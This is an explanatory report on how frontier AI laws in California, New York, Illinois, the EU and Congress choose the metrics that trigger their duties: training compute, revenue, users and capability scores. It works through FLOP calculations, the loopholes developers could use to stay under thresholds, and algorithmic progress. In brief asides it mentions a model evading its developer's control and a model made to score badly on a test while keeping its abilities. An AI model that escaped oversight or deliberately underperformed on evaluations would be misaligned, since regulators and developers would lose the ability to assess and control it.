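# Choosing the trigger metric for frontier AI obligations: compute, cost, revenue, users or capability scores

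## What a trigger metric decides and how to judge one

A trigger metric is the quantity used to decide whether an AI model or its developer has duties under a law. The threshold is the value above which those duties apply. Under California's law on advanced AI, for instance, the first metric is the amount of computation used to train a model, and the threshold is 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted such laws by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union had done so two years earlier. These laws target a small group of developers, which lawmakers have to define in terms that company lawyers and courts can apply.

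### Why a law needs a trigger

Part of the reason is cost. A typical law of this kind requires a developer to publish a safety framework (a document on how it assesses and handles severe risks) and to report serious incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. They must also file disclosure statements and pay fees toward running the scheme, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, the Daily Herald reported. A company with billions in revenue will hardly notice the expense, but a university group or a five-person startup might drop the project because of it.

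The other part is that nobody can measure a model's risk directly. American frontier laws are about "catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for a federal system, defines in a typical way as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident might be an attack with a weapon that the model helped to develop, or the model evading its developer's control. This risk is the probability of a future event, and it depends on who gets hold of the model as well as on what the model can do. So lawmakers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

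### The basic terms

The proxies apply to foundation models, which the FRONTIER Act defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The near-equivalent term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". In the US state laws and the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

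Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or steps of arithmetic, used to make a model. A data center that performs 10^20 operations a second reaches 10^26 in about eleven and a half days, while one that runs ten times slower takes just under four months. The law treats the two models alike because their totals are the same. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a useful comparison of the state bills from the think tank CSIS, mistakenly defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which is the unit for a chip's speed.

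Training compute is a model-based trigger because it measures a property of one model. Revenue or total spending on AI is an entity-based trigger because it measures a property of the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier statutes should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. Legislators mix the two kinds of trigger. California's SB 53 places some duties on anyone who trains a frontier model and heavier ones on those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates are companies under common control, and counting their revenue keeps a firm from escaping the heavier duties by splitting itself up.

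Any trigger can be over-inclusive, covering developers who pose little risk, or under-inclusive, missing developers who pose a lot. The FRONTIER Act requires the official who adjusts its thresholds to aim to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others.

### The California Report on scoping

Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three academics for advice on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed the frontier AI bill SB 1047. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), devotes a chapter to scoping, the choice of whom a rule should reach. It defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a set value and puts entities above that value under more regulatory scrutiny than those below it. American law has many such rules. Businesses with less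 than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall outside the enterprise test of the Fair Labor Standards Act and its record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve.

For foundation models the chapter distinguishes four kinds of quantity:

- Developer-level properties describe the company, for example its number of employees. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with ten employees or fewer from keeping injury logs.
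- Cost-level properties describe what went into the model. Training compute belongs here, and so do dataset size and money.
- Model-level properties describe how the finished model performs, for example on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The counterpart in consumer law is the limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products.
- Impact-level properties describe what happens after release, such as how many commercial users a model has. The EU's Digital Services Act works this way for online platforms, with a line at 45 million monthly users.

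The chapter's parallel for the cost-level kind is the Clean Air Act, under which a plant needs a permit once it can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. The comparison is loose because a ton of pollutant, like lead in a toy, is close to being the harm itself, whereas a FLOP is only an input to something that may or may not be harmful. AI regulators mostly cannot yet measure what they worry about, as environmental and product-safety regulators often can.

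Bommasani and colleagues would choose among the four based first on what the law is meant to do. A legislature that wants to protect startups can exempt firms by headcount or revenue; one worried about misuse of dangerous capabilities should look at evaluation results, and one worried about large-scale disruption should look at impact. The choice also depends on when each quantity can be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns a model's test scores only after development and its reach only after release. It makes little sense to demand good practice in handling training data from a company that learns it is covered a year after it finished training. Quantities also differ in how well people agree on measuring them and in whether anyone outside the company can check the result. On outside checks, Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy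 in New York, where companies decided for themselves whether a rule applied to them and few then complied with it.

They consider generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, and because a size test may cover big companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. They argue that training compute should not be the only metric, though it may work as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. In their view, risk evaluations and observed impact best match the goals of safety policy, but it is unclear which evaluations are reliable, and the developer of an openly released model may not know who uses it. They want lawmakers to be able to replace any metric entirely, as well as change its threshold.

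The working group received more than 60 submissions on its draft, and respondents disagreed about compute thresholds. Some called them useful and necessary, while others wanted a firmer rejection of them. Everyone who wrote about the thresholds acknowledged that they have significant flaws.

### From the statute to five tests

SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report came out, adopted much of this reasoning. Business and Professions Code section 22757.14 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the department took public input until June 1, 2026. It must consider how well a person can determine, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover them, "with an aim toward allowing earlier determinations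 if possible". It must also consider how complex that determination is, preferring simpler ones, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. The department must also consider stakeholder input and consistency with federal and international thresholds, but these concern the process and the surrounding law more than the metric itself.

These criteria would be enough if developers never tried to get around a definition and if any easily measured number would do. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, had supplied what is missing in its response to the draft report. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, advise policymakers to ask whether a definition is risk-tracking, resilient to circumvention, clear and flexible. Clarity largely overlaps with the statute's concern for simplicity. Flexibility depends less on the metric than on who has the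 power to amend the law. Risk-tracking and resistance to circumvention are additions of substance, and together with the statutory criteria they give five tests for any trigger metric:

- Measurability: would two competent people with the same records arrive at the same number, without much argument over method?
- Early knowability: can a developer tell before training begins that it will be covered?
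- Outside verifiability: can a regulator or another third party check the figure without taking the developer's word for it?
- Resistance to avoidance: how hard is it to get under the threshold while building an equally dangerous model?
- Fit with risk: how much over-inclusion and under-inclusion does the metric produce?

If a metric can be measured and known early, a law can apply without a regulator deciding each case. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls such a test "self-executing". It gives the example of an imaginary company, Unicorn, that is planning a large training run. Unicorn's engineers and lawyers can tell from the planned compute and last year's spending that the law will apply, much as they could with a tax threshold.

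An abandoned clause in New York's RAISE Act shows how developers could avoid a trigger. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the act set a lower threshold for models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The clause was probably a reaction to DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just drawn attention to the technique. A developer who reached the same result by another method would have had no obligations, and the final text omits the clause.

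The five tests conflict with one another. A developer first knows its planned inputs, such as chips, time and money, but these are only indirectly related to the harm. Capability scores and user numbers are more directly related to it but arrive later, when some of the duties are no longer useful. No metric is likely to pass all five tests, so it is more useful to compare which tests each metric fails and whether a given law could still work despite those failures.

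### Two purposes behind one number

How to judge a trigger metric depends on what the trigger is for. It may be meant to identify dangerous models or to exempt firms that cannot bear the burden, and much of the disagreement about metrics comes from people who have different purposes in mind. The California statute separates the two purposes, using a compute threshold for the first and a revenue threshold for the second. The department must ensure that "frontier model" applies to models at the frontier of AI development and that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers.

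For some time, a single metric seemed able to identify both capable models and large developers. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a Georgetown University analysis, favored compute because it correlated strongly with capability and because a high threshold would automatically exempt smaller developers. At the time, the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A single metric fails when a capable model is cheap to make or when a rich laboratory sells nothing. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* raises the second problem with an earlier federal draft, whose revenue-only thresholds would have let a well-funded company with no income train frontier models without any obligations under the draft.

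California's choice of a revenue tier can be partly reconciled with its own expert report, which had warned against developer-level thresholds shortly before. Revenue is a poor sign of danger but a reasonable sign of who can afford a compliance department. SB 53 also applies the tier only to developers already past the compute threshold, so it doesn't cover a large company that does only minor AI work. The tier can still miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model. Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, or more so.

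In that case the two purposes conflict, and a better metric would not help. A legislature has to choose between burdening the laboratory and leaving the model uncovered, though it can soften the choice by grading the duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act applies transparency and incident reporting duties from the day a developer crosses the compute line, whatever its revenue, and places the heavier duties on companies with large AI spending. Congressman Scott Franklin, a sponsor, defended the spending test only as a way to spare small firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, he said that it lets smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape". The Center for Data Innovation starts instead from the risk a model poses, and wants Congress to commission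 a definition based on risk-relevant capabilities.

### The main laws and bills

Most American lawmakers have begun with compute and then added financial measures. The clearest case of convergence is New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In Congress, a Senate bill includes a compute threshold (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*), and a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act includes a revenue test (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*). The FRONTIER Act was introduced in July and went to committee the same day (LegiScan,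 *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Law or bill | Metric | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | Law since 2024 |
| EU Digital Services Act (online platforms) | Monthly active users in the EU | 45 million | Law |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training compute | 10^26 operations | Rescinded |
| California SB 1047 | Training compute and training cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
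| California SB 53 | Training compute; annual revenue for the heavier tier | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Law, signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Training compute; annual revenue for the heavier tier | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Training compute, with a further tier for large developers | 10^26 operations | Law, signed July 2026 |
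| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Training compute and annual revenue | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Bill |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Compute cost of one model, and of all models over 12 months | $5 million and $100 million | Bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Training compute | 10^26 operations | Senate bill |
| Great American AI Act | Revenue | $500 million | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
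| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Training compute; for the two heavier tiers, revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | 10^26 operations; $50 million and $1 billion; $5 billion and $10 billion | House bill, introduced July 2026 |

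## Training compute: what is counted and how it can be avoided

Most of these laws and bills depend on training compute, which a developer has to calculate because no meter records it. The calculation can start from the model's design or from the chips used to train it.

### Two ways to calculate the figure

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text that the developer has cut into tokens, meaning words or parts of words. For every token the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working backward from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, the training compute C is therefore roughly:

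C ≈ 6 × P × D

For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and 38 percent of California's 10^26. A model of this size would pass the EU threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens and California's after about 41 trillion.

The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. It suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so counting them all would overstate its training compute. The guidelines also include worked examples for eight small models.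 One with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while another with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22. A threshold based on parameter count alone would catch the second model before the first.

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. One of the eight models took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 percent utilization, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

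The developer can get chip-hours from its bill and peak speed from the chip's data sheet, so most of the uncertainty is in utilization (U). Suppose a developer has logged 62 million H100-hours. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations at 50 percent utilization, which is above California's threshold, but 8.8 × 10^25 at 40 percent, which is below it. The developer can check one method against the other because they rely on different records.

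The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute as long as the provider (the EU's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A reported figure of 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore mean anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so using a less precise number format doesn't reduce the count. Two competent people would usually agree on whether a model is nearer to 10^25 or 10^26, but they could easily disagree about whether a model close to a threshold exceeds it.

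### Where the thresholds come from

Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* (2024), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The act presumes that a model has them once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider can argue against this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which a company cannot calculate. The European Commission's guidelines therefore add a lower compute threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Such a model carries duties on documentation and copyright but not the heavier ones for systemic risk. The threshold is an indicator, and a model trained only to play chess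 falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because its examples of models below 10^23 came from university groups and research nonprofits, which it did not regard as typical of what the act should cover.

The US threshold of 10^26 operations began as a stopgap in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to define the technical conditions under which developers would have to report to the government. Until the secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the secretary had still not replaced that number at the end of 2024.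 President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), but California legislators had already used the number in SB 1047, and they later used it again in SB 53.

The New York State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) dropped the cost condition and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same language, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the threshold to the Biden order. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

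The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's 10^25, a difference that mattered a good deal when legislators chose these numbers. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found about 20 models that appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP and none known to exceed 10^26. The EU threshold therefore applied to existing models, while the American one was meant for the next generation.

### What goes into the total

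Published estimates of a model's compute tend to be lower than the legal figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues, notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. They leave out fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected data set) and reinforcement learning (in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the better attempts).

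Both the EU and the American states include these later stages. The AI Act's preamble counts computation across all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The definition in SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, adds the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to that of the first training run. The EU rules are otherwise far more detailed.

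| Compute spent on | EU, for the 10^25 threshold | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | Not mentioned |
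| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | No | Not mentioned |
| Training separate reward models | No | Not mentioned |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer reuses | Yes | Yes, where the developer modifies a preceding model |

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, could make the largest difference. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed them all to find those ten. The state laws refer only to the "original training run", which is hard to read as covering text generated beforehand. A developer that spends 2 × 10^25 operations on private synthetic data and 9 × 10^25 on training has used 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU's method. On a literal reading of the state definition, it has used 9 × 10^25 and is below the threshold.

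In the EU, compute used on discarded work does not count if it improved the model only through what people learned from it. Examples are an experiment that leads to a better training method and a batch of synthetic data that the developer throws away. Compute from an abandoned run does count if the developer starts the next model from its weights, because part of the old model carries over into the new one. The state laws refer to the original training run in the singular, which suggests that they exclude abandoned runs, though none of them addresses the point.

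For the lower threshold of 10^23, providers need to count only compute that directly changed the model's parameters. This spares smaller companies from reconstructing how they made their data.

### When another company modifies the model

Many companies build on models that others have trained. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, this happens when the company's modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The duties on documentation, copyright and training data then cover only the modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

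The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have been stricter for those who modify large models. If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the first company had published that figure, the modifier could have used up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times as much. The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

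The American definitions handle this case less well. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later modifications, but its definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This keeps a small company from becoming a frontier developer just by fine-tuning a frontier model. But suppose one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company continues the training with 5 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used enough to meet it, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. Under the EU guidelines, the second company would be the provider of a model with systemic risk.

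Splitting the work on purpose would be riskier. New York and Illinois define a person to include a group of persons acting in concert, so two firms that planned the split together might count as one developer.

### Early estimates and unchecked reports

Training compute can be estimated early, and the EU rules rely on that. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A provider that expects to cross 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring, because later fine-tuning adds to the total. California's definition also applies before the threshold is reached, because it covers a person who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use the necessary compute.

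Outside verification is much weaker, because regulators depend on what the developer tells them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none has an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure is accurate, that a company has disclosed all its relevant runs, or that it has not worked around the threshold.

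New York and Illinois require a developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering its release date, languages, output types and intended uses, among other things, but the report does not have to state the training compute. Illinois's annual audit could in principle expose a false calculation, since the auditor gets access to the necessary materials. But only a company that already accepts that it is a large frontier developer will hire an auditor, so the audit is little help against a company that wrongly reports itself below the threshold.

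The EU is better placed because, since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its demands for information and its own model evaluations with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider that failed to notify it. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and plans to use formal powers when those fail. By demanding documents, the Commission can check whether a company's account is consistent, but it doesn't get an independent measurement.

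Cloud companies already have better evidence, because they record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing. At 50 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 56 million H100-hours, equal to 20,000 chips running for nearly four months. Ansari rates such records as usable now, but they don't cover developers that own their data centers, and no single provider can see all of a run that a customer has divided among several. Software that recognizes AI training from patterns in power and network use has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site but can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation.

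The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant counter on the chip. H100 chips already have counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can get at them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Until then, the best check on a large developer is probably its cloud bills, its chip purchases and employees who know what it trained. Together, these would make it hard to hide a run several times over the threshold, but would be unlikely to expose a company that reports 9 × 10^25 operations when it used 1.1 × 10^26.

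### Loopholes in the definition

A developer can also stay below a threshold without misreporting anything. Pistillo and Villalobos examine the definitions in the Biden order, the AI Act and SB 1047 and identify several ways to do so. One is to spend more computation each time the model answers a question, which no count of training operations would include. The others rely on what a definition leaves out of the training total, and better drafting can fix at least part of that problem.

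The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to train in two steps. A developer with a model just under the threshold could continue training it on general data and call the second step fine-tuning. The Biden order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047 covered fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, but only if the starting model was already above 10^26, so a model that started below that threshold could apparently have passed it through fine-tuning without being regulated. The AI Act closes this gap with the word "cumulative", and the three state laws close it by expressly mentioning fine-tuning.

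Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They worry that counting all of it would include the small amounts that developers use to make models follow instructions or behave safely, and they point out that more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models were on one public website at the end of 2024. They base the 15 percent figure on earlier research into how a model's error falls as compute grows. On the curve they use, 14.4 percent more compute reduces the error by 2 percent, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation.

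The derivation is weaker than its precision suggests. The curve describes additional pre-training, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge a case in which a well-chosen method drastically improved a model's performance on particular tasks with 1 percent of the original compute or less. They also state that a model developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would reach the American threshold under their rule, but this is true only if the developer fine-tunes it with nearly six times its original compute. A company's own models have little need for a minimum, since small amounts of compute are easy to add to the total and rarely change the result. A minimum makes more sense for outsiders who modify someone else's model, and the EU guidelines apply theirs to this group. By the same curve, the EU's one-third rule corresponds to an error reduction of about 4 percent.

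Developers can also reduce the compute counted for a new model by using an existing model as its teacher, as in distillation. Kickstarting, a related technique from reinforcement learning, uses a trained system to guide a new one. In one experiment, the new system needed only about a tenth as many steps to match the performance of a system trained from scratch. A company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a cheaper model derived from it. The EU guidelines do not require the company to add a distillation teacher's compute to that of the product.

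Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a law either cover every model whose teacher exceeded the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for models built this way, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first option is easier to justify, although a developer that used another company's model as the teacher may not know how much compute went into it. The second relies on a compute saving of "up to" ten times, a figure from experiments that mostly were not designed to measure it. The largest saving in their own chart of distilled language models is 60 percent. If most developers came to reuse older models in some way, the lower threshold would also become the normal one without any legislature having chosen it.

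An unreleased teacher model is less of a problem under the state laws than under the Biden order, which did not address the issue. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier developer by the models it trains, so a company that trained a teacher with more than 10^26 operations qualifies even if it never releases the model. It must report critical safety incidents involving the teacher. The student model it sells, trained with less compute, may still not need a transparency report, because that duty applies only to frontier models.

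In model expansion, a developer takes a trained model, adds new parameters and trains the larger version. Each stage might use 7 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. The Biden order left it unclear whether to add the stages together. The European Commission has since required providers to count the compute used to produce any weights they start from. The state laws' phrase "other material modifications" should also bring both stages into the total when one developer does both.

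Adding up the compute used in each stage does not help if the total itself is lower. In studies collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, expansion saved between 20 and 76 percent of compute, so a developer might match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations using half as many. They suggest a United States threshold of 5 × 10^25 operations for expanded models, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious. A legislature that accepted this would need a separate threshold for each technique that saves compute, and would have to revise the list as engineers found new techniques.

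An early draft of SB 1047 avoided such a list by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That wording would have applied to all these techniques, but developers could no longer have used a simple calculation before training to find out whether the law covered them.

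## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

Even a well-drafted definition of training compute is useful only if compute is related to danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case that it is.

### The case for compute

Their argument has three premises:

- More compute yields more capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks.
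- More capability yields more potential for harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. People also use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, which raises the cost of its failures.
- Cutting compute to escape the law also cuts capability. A developer that keeps the same design and training method but shortens the run gets a weaker model. It could avoid a test-based trigger more cheaply, by making the model do badly on the test while leaving its abilities intact.

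None of these relationships is exact. A model's loss can improve smoothly while its ability at a particular task jumps or declines. The harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Because compute is linked to risk only through several imperfect correlations, Heim and Koessler call it "a very crude proxy for risk".

They therefore want compute to serve only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model's capabilities and assess its risks, and the results should decide which safeguards the model needs. The regulator may require a few precautions immediately, such as strong security for the model's weights, if the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to run a round of tests, but if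 it misses a dangerous one, that model may get no official attention. Evidence of capable models below the threshold therefore matters most.

### Small models that beat larger ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that more compute does not reliably yield more capability. Hooker, who then headed the AI company Cohere's research lab, points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner training data, better fine-tuning and better model designs, which add little or nothing to training compute.

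But these comparisons count parameters, not compute. Later figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, support Hooker more directly. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability score, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
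|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than 1 percent of the compute. That comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative and Epoch suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The comparison between GPT-4 and Kimi K2.5, which scored 22 points higher, is firmer. On these estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP includes GPT-4 but excludes Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The score measures general ability, not danger, and developers can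 tune a model to do well on benchmarks, but a 22-point gap is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict what a given amount of compute will produce. Scaling laws predict loss, and researchers have often fitted them to fewer than 100 models. They are much less reliable for particular abilities, some of which improve erratically, although programming ability has followed a fairly predictable curve. Hooker concludes that no lawmaker has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and would prefer a threshold that changes with each year's models and uses several measures. This is a serious objection to treating the threshold as the point where danger begins. It matters less if the threshold is a first filter, which only has to be low enough to include the models worth testing.

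### The falling price of a capability

The compute needed for a given level of capability falls every year, a trend that researchers call algorithmic progress. Suppose a capability takes C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it takes:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

With r = 3, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach takes 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later. A developer could then use a ninth of the compute to match a model that had just reached California's threshold. At the same rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, below even the EU's threshold.

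A common but conservative estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier figure of 2.83, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. Other methods give much higher numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that reached the same capability with less compute over time and found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but it describes the method as "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did a similar exercise using the model that had reached each capability level with the least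 compute so far, and estimated a 60-fold yearly reduction.

The best recent survey of this evidence, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its own best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The range makes a great difference to how long a threshold keeps its meaning:

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for a 10^26 capability to need only 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
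|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10^24 |
| 50 times | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

The estimates differ so much because companies often keep their training compute secret and because each benchmark becomes too easy for new models within a few years, which leaves few data points for any one level of capability. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training.

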